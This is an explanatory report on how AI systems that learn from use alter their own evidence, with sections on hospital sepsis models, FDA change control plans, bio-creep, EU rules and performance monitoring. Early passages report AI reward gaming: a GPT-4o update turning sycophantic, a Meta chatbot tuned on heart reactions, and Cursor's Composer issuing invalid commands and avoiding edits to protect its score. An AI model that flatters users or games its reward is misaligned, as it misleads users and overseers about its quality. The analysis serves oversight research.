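The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company ran A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on them.

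Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

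The hypothetical hospital's quality committee could make the same mistake if it used nurses' acceptance of flags to judge a model that the vendor had trained on the nurses' responses.

Meta deliberately tested how strongly a chatbot responds to this kind of reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts from real users. They then used the predictions as a training reward. With a small weight on this reward, the chatbot received 9.7% more hearts, and with a larger weight 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When they optimized too heavily for the reward, the chatbot began to end conversations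 with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The prediction model therefore predicted hearts very accurately, but hearts are a poor guide to whether an answer is safe. For example, Han and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

Still, recent research suggests that user feedback isn't the main source of sycophancy in chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The models were already about as sycophantic after learning from example answers as they were at the end. Training on preferences between answers increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A hospital that found its system too agreeable might have to examine the original training data as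 well as the feedback.

The effect of feedback also depends on who gives it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. For false claims about moral or personal matters, however, users voting on a public website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The public voters were judging answers to their own questions, as a clinician does when she accepts or overrides advice about her own patient.

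### When more users make a better product

A company whose product learns from use can gain a commercial advantage from the loop. Suppose a vendor signs up 100 hospitals, and the improvement from their data attracts 50 more. If each later group brings in half its own number, the vendor ends up with 200. If the first 100 attracted 120 instead, and later groups kept the same ratio, each new group would be larger than the last until additional data improved the product less or the vendor ran out of hospitals. The outcome depends on how much additional data improves the product and how strongly customers respond to it.

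Improvements usually get smaller as data accumulate, and Aridor and colleagues cite broader evidence of diminishing returns. Suppose a model's avoidable error, in percentage points, is 100 divided by the square root of the number of cases it has learned from. A leading vendor with a million cases has an avoidable error of 0.1 points, and a rival with 10,000 has an error of 1 point. The rival has a hundredth of the data but is only 0.9 points behind, a difference hospitals might not notice.

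For a condition that affects one in 1,000 of these patients, the leader has 1,000 cases and an error of about 3 points, while the rival has 10 cases and an error of about 32 points. A dominant vendor's advantage is therefore likely to last longest for rare conditions, where hospitals also find it hardest to check whether a model is right. Better methods can narrow the gap, as they did for Netflix's moderately popular titles, but they did little for Netflix titles with hardly any viewers.

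Singh and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which a year's head start becomes a growing advantage. Their account leaves out these diminishing returns and treats every record as equally informative. If clinicians copy the model's answer in 95% of a leader's million records, only 50,000 contain an independent judgement. A rival that could get access to 100,000 records from hospitals that don't use any model would have more independent evidence about the correct answers.

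A dominant vendor could make such records scarce, because if it supplies nearly every hospital, there are few places where anyone can see what happens without its system. Vaid and colleagues' kidney simulation showed that an older model's effects on the records can also affect a new model, so even a successful competitor might train its model on data that the leader had shaped. Fybish and Susnjak add that firms whose predictions strongly affect behaviour can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for them.

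A vendor can also use data from one customer to improve the product for that customer alone. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes programming tools, is exploring this for its coding model, Composer. A hospital with a model adapted to its own patients would lose that adaptation if it changed vendors. It might therefore stay with a product that is no longer the best available, even if data from other hospitals had stopped giving the vendor much advantage.

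### What is different in a hospital

Feedback is slower in medicine than in programming. Programmers usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. At that rate, Composer could go through about as many versions in a day as the hypothetical hospital's system does in four years. After one round of improvements, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

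This speed helped Cursor find mistakes in its training process. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because unwritten code couldn't lower its score. Cursor's staff noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. A hospital that drops records before retraining could create a similar blind spot, but might need years to notice it.

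Fast feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. ChatGPT users gave their ratings immediately, and those ratings still favoured the flawed update. A nurse can dismiss a sepsis flag in seconds, but staff may never learn whether the patient would have developed sepsis without treatment.

The other fields also lack a perfect record of the truth. Police records omit crimes that no one discovers or reports, and a house's price can't be observed apart from the influence of its estimate. Medicine has a more independent check than either when a pathologist can examine a biopsy without knowing the model's answer. But when treatment changes the outcome, medicine is worse off than Netflix, which can keep thousands of subscribers on an old system for comparison and only give them somewhat worse recommendations. If a hospital withheld a useful warning from patients, some of them could die.

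People's freedom to leave also affects the loop. A Netflix subscriber can search for a film or cancel, and a seller can ignore Zillow and see what buyers offer. Malik and Manzoor regard the seller's alternative as unusual, since someone using a search engine has no realistic way to get the same results from other people. Leaving protects the person who leaves, but it can make the system look better. If 70 of 100 users like a chatbot and half of the other 30 stop using it, approval among its users rises from 70% to 82%.

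Patients in the invented hospital can't easily opt out of the sepsis protocol, and their nurses have to follow it. Residents of a heavily patrolled district similarly have no say in where the program sends officers. But residents of the other district can still call the police when a crime occurs. The nearest equivalent for a hospital is a patient whom the system didn't flag and who later turns out to have sepsis, and the hospital will learn of this only if the patient comes back or another hospital passes on the diagnosis.

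## Who controls updates

Update control is the power to decide when a deployed model changes, which data and test are used, and whether the old version can be restored. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model within hours without asking anyone outside the company, but in medicine, hospitals, vendors and regulators usually share these decisions. How they divide this power matters for the argument's fifth premise, that independent checking does not keep pace, because an update is a natural occasion for an independent check.

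### Six powers and who holds them

Control over updates consists of six powers: choosing the data, starting a change, testing it, approving it, announcing it and reversing it. In the invented hospital, the vendor chose the data, adding nurses' dismissals of flags to the training set, and it started each retraining and ran the tests. Nobody was responsible for approving the change. The quality committee saw the AUC of 0.90 afterwards and used it to decide how much authority to give the flag, not whether to replace the old model.

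The usual division depends on who built the system and where it runs.

| Power | Device maker's product | Record vendor's model | Hospital's own model | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Maker | Vendor, sometimes with the hospital | Hospital | Model's developer |
| Starting a change | Maker | Vendor | Hospital | Model's developer |
| Testing it | Maker | Vendor, and the hospital if it has the staff | Hospital | Developer tests the model; whoever builds on it tests the finished product |
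| Approving it | Regulator for major changes, maker for minor ones | Vendor, then often a hospital committee | Hospital committee | Model's developer |
| Announcing it | Maker | Vendor | Hospital | Developer, as far as the contract requires |
| Reversing it | Maker | Vendor, though the hospital can switch the model off | Hospital | Developer, while it still offers the old version |

The companies that supply hospitals' record software often include prediction models with it. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic, the largest such company in the US, had changed its sepsis model so that hospitals could train it on their own patients' records. This gave hospitals some control over the data, but Epic still controlled the design. The FDA has authority over such a model only if it counts as a medical device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach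 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software is meant to support a clinician's judgement rather than replace it, and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice.

A hosted language model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it for many customers at once. OpenAI alone decided when to release its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and when to withdraw it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorized, advises device makers in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning the same test every night to catch unannounced changes. If an update alters the answer for 1% of patients, a random set of 300 test cases has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. But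 a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so the device maker would have to repeat each case several times to tell an update from ordinary variation.

Reversing an update does not fully undo the effects of using and retraining a system. In the withheld-treatment example with reliance at 0.9, use and retraining together raised the death rate from 10% to 53%. Going back to the first model, if someone had kept a copy, would lower the rate to 18% but not to the original 10%, because clinicians would still be acting on the predictions. The records from the intervening years would also remain and could distort the next model's predictions.

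### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A maker that significantly changes an authorized device normally has to send the FDA a new application, so retraining a model every year could mean applying every year. A predetermined change control plan describes future changes that the maker can make without a new application once the FDA has approved the plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them.

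The FDA's final guidance asks the maker for three parts. The maker first describes each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. It then sets out a protocol covering the new data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update reaches users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together. A version that fails its tests doesn't go into use. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the maker avoids a new application only if it carries out the changes exactly as planned.

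A plan can cover only changes that keep the device within its intended use, so a maker could not use one to turn a tool that flags possible sepsis into a tool that orders antibiotics. The changes also have to be specific enough to test, which rules out a general permission to keep learning. Under the law Congress passed in December 2022, the device must already be safe and effective without the changes, so a maker can't launch a weak product on the promise of later improvement.

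An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020. The software shows a nurse or other user without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA singled out the product's use of a change control plan. The task is well suited to such a plan because experts can judge later whether a picture is good enough, without knowing which version of the software guided the scan. The maker can therefore test a new version against judgements that the old one did not influence.

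Few devices have followed this route so far. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, and most of them have no such plan. Makers of devices without a plan can still make minor changes under their own quality procedures, but they need a new application for significant ones.

A sepsis flag would be harder to cover with such a plan than an ultrasound guide. Suppose the invented vendor's plan allowed yearly retraining as long as each new version's AUC on the latest hospital records was at least 0.85. The third model would pass with 0.90, even if the improvement came from extra blood tests on flagged patients. The vendor would have followed the plan, so the FDA would have no reason to object. A plan protects patients from contaminated data only if its protocol requires testing on records that the system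 has not influenced.

Contaminated test data can also block a good update. Suppose the current version is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and a proposed version corrects 4 of these errors without making new ones. Clinicians have copied the current version's answer into the chart for 80% of patients and recorded the correct answer for the rest. Measured against these labels, the current version appears wrong about only 2 patients in 100, while the proposed version appears wrong about 4.4, mostly because its corrections differ from the copied answers. In this example, the better version looks worse whenever clinicians copy more than half of the answers. Whoever controls the test data therefore has much of the power to approve updates, even if someone else has the formal authority.

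The plan also covers changes to the software but not changes in its authority. When the hypothetical hospital wrote the flag into its sepsis protocol, the vendor had changed nothing that the FDA would review, and the hospital had no duty to check whether the vendor's evidence supported a binding rule.

### Acceptable updates that add up to a worse system

Even with perfect test data, checking each update separately may not be enough, because small declines can add up. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon call this problem "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A company can get a new drug approved by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the one approved before it, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is much worse than the first.

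A series of permitted updates can make a sepsis model worse. Suppose the vendor may install a new version if its detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below that of the version it replaces. The first model detects 60% of cases, and each of the next four updates loses 1.5 points. Every update passes, but the final version detects 54% and misses 30 more patients a year. If the vendor had to compare each version with the original, the second update would fail because it would be 3 points worse.

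A vendor wouldn't knowingly install four inferior versions, but it might not be able to tell that they are inferior. With 500 sepsis cases a year, a measured detection rate of 60% will be off by more than 2 percentage points in about one year in three by chance alone. The risk also grows with repeated submissions. If a test lets through 5% of unacceptable updates and the vendor submits 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

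Feng and colleagues simulated several policies for approving changes automatically. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not limit the total number of errors. They then designed policies that control errors across the whole series of changes, partly by treating the permitted chance of error as an allowance that each test reduces and a successful update can partly restore. These policies limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial changes.

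This means regulators can largely solve bio-creep through how they write approval rules, at least in the setting that Feng and colleagues studied. The researchers assumed that the population and the source of data stay constant. Neither assumption holds for a system that changes treatment or testing, and the guarantees don't extend to labels that the system has altered. The original version is also an imperfect standard, because its performance can decline as patients and treatments change. A new version might then easily pass a comparison with the original, yet be worse than the original was when the FDA approved it. A fixed minimum, such as detecting 58% of cases, would prevent this.

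A similar chain can run between products. The Congressional Research Service explains that most authorized AI devices went through a pathway in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 2022 law closes one route to bio-creep. If a device has changed under a plan, another maker can compare its own device only with the version that the FDA originally authorized.

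### Devices built on generative AI

A change control plan works when the maker can list the changes in advance. Makers of devices based on generative AI, such as language models, often can't. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that changes to the model, its instructions, the documents it searches or the filters on its answers are hard to specify ahead of time.

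On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper invites answers to questions but sets no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years, since the FDA's 2019 paper on learning software took several years to lead to its main guidance documents.

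*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes placing each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, which has four steps: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

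Examples that Innolitics takes from the paper show why the FDA needs both. A device that only provides information carries little risk when it advises putting hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, but a great deal when it advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Similarly, a device that acts on its own is less risky when it prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection than when it starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

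The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. A chatbot that begins with general facts may end up telling a patient what to do, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the instruction less directive. A maker also cannot avoid risk by having the chatbot send everyone to hospital, because the FDA counts unnecessary referrals as a risk.

The first axis of the FDA's grid resembles the scale of authority, but it describes what the software does, while authority also depends on what a hospital requires of its staff. A sepsis flag that nurses may ignore could occupy the same place on the grid as one they must obey. If a hospital began requiring nurses to obey the flag, the maker would not have to move its device on the grid unless the FDA decided to count such rules as part of the intended use.

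### Changes after approval

The paper distinguishes changes by who or what causes them. According to Arnold & Porter, the maker may update or retrain the device, the model may keep evolving in use, or another company that developed the underlying model may change it. The FDA is considering a range of controls, from documents the maker keeps in its own files to authorization before each change. It has not yet decided which changes would need which control.

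Before approval, the FDA would have the maker test the finished device on a broad set of tasks, much as medical schools test students. The results would become the baseline for later versions, and the maker would repeat the tests after a change to see whether safety or effectiveness had declined. Comparing new versions with an early one is the main protection against bio-creep, and these tests would make that possible as long as the FDA doesn't let the baseline move with each update.

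Lenz identifies a gap in the current rules. Makers must recheck a device after changing its design, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz therefore suggests repeating the tests periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. Lenz also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervision, which would raise the problem of lenient and erratic AI judges that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe.

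If another company supplies the underlying model, the device maker may not learn when the model changes. In a paper, the FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files on their models, including their commitments to notify customers of updates. The device maker would still have to prove that its device is safe. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics).

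Makers can also limit what an update changes. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language model that conducts the conversation around a fixed clinical protocol. A new version from the model's developer might misinterpret what a patient says, but it could not rewrite the protocol. The maker therefore keeps control of the protocol but has less flexibility.

In the most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would gain business from the change and has campaigned for it since 2024, argues that a study before approval tests one version of a system in one population, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It concludes that the FDA would get more evidence and makers would spend less.

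Regulators would probably get more evidence, but its quality might fall. If they accept a more limited study before launch, they lose some of the last evidence that the device hasn't influenced, and the device may have influenced much of the evidence they get in return. Repeating a fixed set of tests avoids this problem because using the device on patients doesn't change the answers to old cases, but these tests don't show what happens to patients when clinicians rely on the device. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously allowed a similar trade in principle but has been reluctant to make it.

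### Who should be responsible

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs. But its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes using a device's position on the grid to determine its legal class or route to approval. The Chamber warns that a small difference in how a maker describes its device could bring much heavier requirements, so makers would design their products around the boundaries.

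*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Device makers have resisted some duties this could involve. According to MedTech Dive, their trade group AdvaMed opposed universal requirements in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring, preferring existing quality rules adjusted to each product's risk.

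The providers are right that a hospital is poorly placed to vouch for a model if it can't see the training data or stop the developer from changing the model. But only the hospital knows whether its nurses must follow a flag, whether it has reassigned the staff who used to check unflagged patients, and whether doctors now order more blood tests. If the law made the developer solely responsible, the developer would need this information, and the hospital would have less reason to collect it.

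### Models that hospitals build themselves

When a hospital builds its own model, it can hold all six powers. The teams behind CHARTwatch in Toronto and the delirium model at Mount Sinai knew their wards, had access to the charts and could discuss a change with the people who would use it. The Toronto team was inclined not to retrain, and either team could make that choice without losing a customer. The disadvantage is that the same institution builds the model, tests it and benefits from its success.

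In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create a separate legal framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarizes the proposal, and three experts who spoke to RAPS supported it.

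There is a good case for treating academic centres differently from commercial vendors. If each small correction required a commercial application, a hospital might keep using a model it knew to be out of date. An academic centre also has statisticians and can gather independent labels more easily than a distant vendor can. But its records can still be contaminated by the model's influence on care. A separate framework would best limit the growth of a model's authority if it required someone outside the model's team to approve updates and to see evidence from patients whose care the model had not guided. It would also need to cover models shared with smaller hospitals, which may lack the staff to test them.

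### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software.

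The article addresses the right problem but may cover only part of it. Its wording clearly fits a model that changes with each new patient, but it's less clear whether a model that a vendor retrains once a year "continues to learn". The article also refers only to biased outputs, though unbiased outputs can contaminate the data too. For example, a correct sepsis alarm that leads to successful treatment leaves a misleading label.

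The Act also has a counterpart to the American plans. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. This exemption does not remove the separate requirements for significant changes under the EU's medical device rules.

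Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the legal duties of the system's provider. A hospital that retrains a system locally to keep control over the data may therefore also become responsible for testing and documentation, which it might prefer to leave to the vendor.

None of these duties binds medical device makers yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed that the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. Article 15(4) may therefore affect hospitals much later than planned, or only through the medical device rules.

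The UK regulates medical software mainly under device regulations from 2002, which don't mention learning systems. In 2023 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for change control plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and should cover the product's whole life. The principles alone don't permit a maker to change a device. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials have since discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

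### When the same patient gets a different answer

An update that regulators approve can improve a system on every measure and still leave clinicians worse informed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour.

Suppose the old and new sepsis models each flag 1,250 patients a year but have only 1,000 of them in common. The new model replaces 250 of the patients the old one would have flagged with 250 others, so the hospital's totals don't change. A nurse who sees about 12 flags a year has little chance of noticing. She may have learned from experience that the old flag was unreliable in patients with kidney failure. If the update fixes that weakness and introduces one in patients with cancer, she'll dismiss good flags in patients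 with kidney failure and trust bad ones in patients with cancer.

The nurse couldn't have explained the old model's calculations, but she could still learn when to doubt it. An update can make that knowledge wrong without warning. Explaining the new model's answer does not solve this problem, because she needs to know how it differs from the answer the old model would have given.

Hatherley considers several remedies, including explanations that compare the old and new versions, reports that developers revise with each update, and updates that stay compatible with earlier behaviour, but all have drawbacks. Comparing versions for every patient would give busy clinicians more to read. A compatible update avoids new errors in cases that the old model got right, so users' experience remains valid, but the developer may have to give up some accuracy. If the old model had learned to underestimate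 risk in some group, compatibility could also preserve part of that mistake.

Announcing changes by patient group would be a modest improvement. A nurse would learn more from a notice that the flag now catches more sepsis in patients with kidney failure and less in patients with cancer than from an AUC. The vendor would also have to check each group separately, as Bilionis and colleagues did.

A system's versions can differ between hospitals as well as over time. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that if each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, two hospitals may use different models under the same name. A patient who moves between them could get two different risk estimates on the same day. Local learning may make the system work better for each hospital's patients, but it makes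 evidence from one hospital less useful to others and could give some patients worse care because of where they live.

### Whether learning from patients is research

Regulators decide whether a change is safe enough for future patients, but they don't usually consider whether the patients whose records produced the change should have had a say. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine Be Classified as Research?* that there is a strong initial case for treating continuous learning as research and the patients involved as research subjects. Hospitals would then generally need ethics committee approval, and often the patients' consent.

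The US rules on research with human subjects give this view some support. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A learning system collects data systematically, and a vendor that sells the improved model to other hospitals expects the results to apply there too. Patients also bear some risk, since each receives care guided by a version that will be improved for later patients.

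But all medicine has this feature to some extent. Surgeons improve with practice, and hospitals revise their procedures after reviewing what went wrong, usually without calling it research. Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, reject the sharp line between research and care. They argue that patients have some obligation to contribute to learning, and that the health system is obliged to respect patients and avoid imposing needless risks on them. Requiring consent could also distort the data. If frail patients refused more often, the model would learn less about the people most likely to need it.

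It matters whether the hospital changes patients' care in order to learn. Retraining on old charts doesn't change their care, because it has already been given. If the hospital instead set a threshold of 6% on some wards and 10% on others to see which worked better, it would be running an experiment, even if a useful one. Withholding the system's advice from some patients to keep their records free of its influence also changes care in order to learn.

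If all learning were classified as research, hospitals might avoid planned comparisons, which need the most justification and produce the best evidence, and keep retraining on records from the system's routine use. Exempting all learning from research rules would leave patients subject to experiments that nobody had reviewed. A narrower rule could let hospitals retrain on these records with public notice and oversight, but require ethical review when they vary treatment or withhold advice to learn from the result. At present, whoever builds the model usually chooses the data. Under this rule, an ethics committee would share that power.

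## How oversight can track a system that alters its own evidence

The argument that authority can outgrow its evidence depends on its fifth premise, that independent checking does not keep pace. Hospitals can monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what later happens to patients, but this comparison is harder to interpret when clinicians act on the predictions. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, made this comparison at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for a model that predicts readmissions. In the last year of their data, the hospital seemed to have fewer readmissions than the model predicted. It was impossible to tell from the figures whether the hospital was getting better at keeping patients well or the model was getting worse.

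### Why leaving out treated patients is not enough

A hospital can't reliably monitor a model using only untreated patients, even though treatment can't have changed their outcomes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. In their example, a model predicts readmission within 30 days, and clinicians can book a follow-up appointment to prevent it. They tend to book one for the patients at highest risk, so the flagged patients who don't get an appointment are healthier than flagged patients in general.

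Suppose the model flags 200 patients. Without follow-up, 100 of them have a 70% chance of readmission and the other 100 have a 30% chance, so the flags are right half the time. Clinicians can see who looks sicker and book follow-up appointments for 90 of the first group and 50 of the second. Of the 60 flagged patients without appointments, about 22 return to hospital, or 37%, which makes the model look much worse than it is. If clinicians then lost trust in it and stopped booking appointments, the figure would rise to 50%, and a monitoring chart would show an improvement although the model hadn't changed.

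In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a monitor that did not account for this problem performed inconsistently. It raised the alarm sooner than any other method when the model deteriorated for all patients, partly because measured accuracy had already dropped when the model came into use, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Feng and colleagues also list ways a model could distort the records without any change in treatment. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model has marked as high-risk.

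### Recording who saw which prediction

A log of the system's use makes the other remedies easier. For each prediction, it would record the model version, who saw the output and when, what the clinician had already decided, and what happened next.

Vanderbilt's stored predictions show why this is useful. The hospital also has a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In early 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Within the original group, it was still only 22. Davis and colleagues could tell because they knew which patients the model had scored.

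A log can also limit how much data developers have to distrust. Suppose the invented hospital's log shows that nobody opened 700 of the first year's 1,250 flags until the patient's outcome was known. Those flags can't have influenced care, so at most 550 of the records are contaminated. But the 700 may not be typical, because nurses could have ignored flags mainly for patients who looked well.

Storing all this costs little, but recording their reasons takes clinicians time. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, also argue that medical decisions are so complex that even a full record would not show how much the score influenced each one.

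### Monitoring untreated patients at each level of risk

Jean Feng, who led the study of bio-creep, has also developed a way to monitor a model using untreated patients, even though they differ from treated ones. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how to monitor calibration instead of an overall figure such as the AUC. One check, for example, is whether 30% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% still fall ill. If clinicians start to treat more high-risk patients, fewer are left untreated, but the hospital can still compare them with earlier patients at the same predicted risk. Four of the six researchers work at the FDA.

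The method has five steps.

1. Choose a starting period in which nobody suspects a problem, and estimate how often the outcome followed each predicted risk among untreated patients.
2. For each new untreated patient, calculate how far the outcome departs from that expectation.
3. Add up these departures from every possible starting date until today, and keep the largest total. Chance departures tend to cancel out, while those due to a lasting change accumulate.
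4. Simulate many series of patients in which nothing changes, and set a limit that the total would cross in only, say, 10% of them.
5. If the real total crosses the limit, raise an alarm so that staff can look for the cause.

The method works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, clinicians' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how those patients would fare untreated. This fails in the readmission example, because the clinicians could see which flagged patients were sicker. The second assumption lets clinicians use such unrecorded information, provided that the resulting gap between untreated patients and patients in general stays constant over time. Under this assumption, the hospital can detect a change in calibration but can't learn the patients' true risk. A preprint of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk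 prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022), reports a test that deliberately broke the second assumption. When clinicians changed how they chose patients just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, locked it, and simulated monitoring from December 2019. The monitoring raised an alarm in late 2020. They suggest several causes, including a different mix of patients during the pandemic and a change in how the anaesthesia department gave anti-nausea drugs. The drug change is a problem for the method because it may have altered which patients went untreated. They had also set the alarm limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm.

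When the researchers retrained the model continually, no alarm sounded, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. They present this as a way to let a model learn while checking that it stays reliable. But an AUC of 0.59 is only slightly better than chance, so a model can pass this check and still be of little use. The two tests also covered different periods. Monitoring of the retrained model began in October 2020, months after the change that seems to have set off the first alarm. Because the researchers used old records, no clinician had acted on either model's predictions.

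### How trust slows the alarm

The method needs untreated patients, but fewer high-risk patients go untreated when clinicians trust the model more. In the preprint, Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This over-trust greatly delayed the alarm when the model had deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients. It made little difference when the model had deteriorated equally for low-risk patients, because they were still untreated and the method could detect the problem in them.

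The published version also tested a common alternative, which counts each untreated patient several times to stand in for similar patients who received treatment. When trust was high, this method never detected the deterioration.

By a rough calculation, the delay could range from weeks to years, depending on the share of patients clinicians treat. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a predicted risk of 60%, but their true risk without treatment has risen to 75%. A simple statistical test needs about 80 untreated patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If clinicians treat 20% of these patients, the hospital will have enough untreated patients in about five weeks. If they treat 98%, it will take four years. Once the invented hospital's protocol requires treatment for every flagged patient, the hospital may never have enough untreated patients for the test.

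This strongly supports the fifth premise for hospitals that rely on routine records. Giving the system more authority doesn't bring more checking, and it leaves the hospital with fewer of the patients it needs to check the system.

Randomly assigning treatment could restore some of the lost evidence, but it does not always speed up detection. In the readmission simulations, it helped when the model had become worse at predicting outcomes for patients who received follow-up. It slowed detection when the problem concerned patients without follow-up, because random assignment left fewer patients without follow-up than clinicians' own decisions did.

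### Keeping some patients outside the system

The hospital sets aside a hold-out group of patients, ideally chosen at random, and doesn't show clinicians the system's output for them. These patients can still receive any treatment their clinicians think they need. Developers then train the next model on this group alone. They can't use patients who had a score but no treatment, because a clinician who saw the score had some reason not to treat them.

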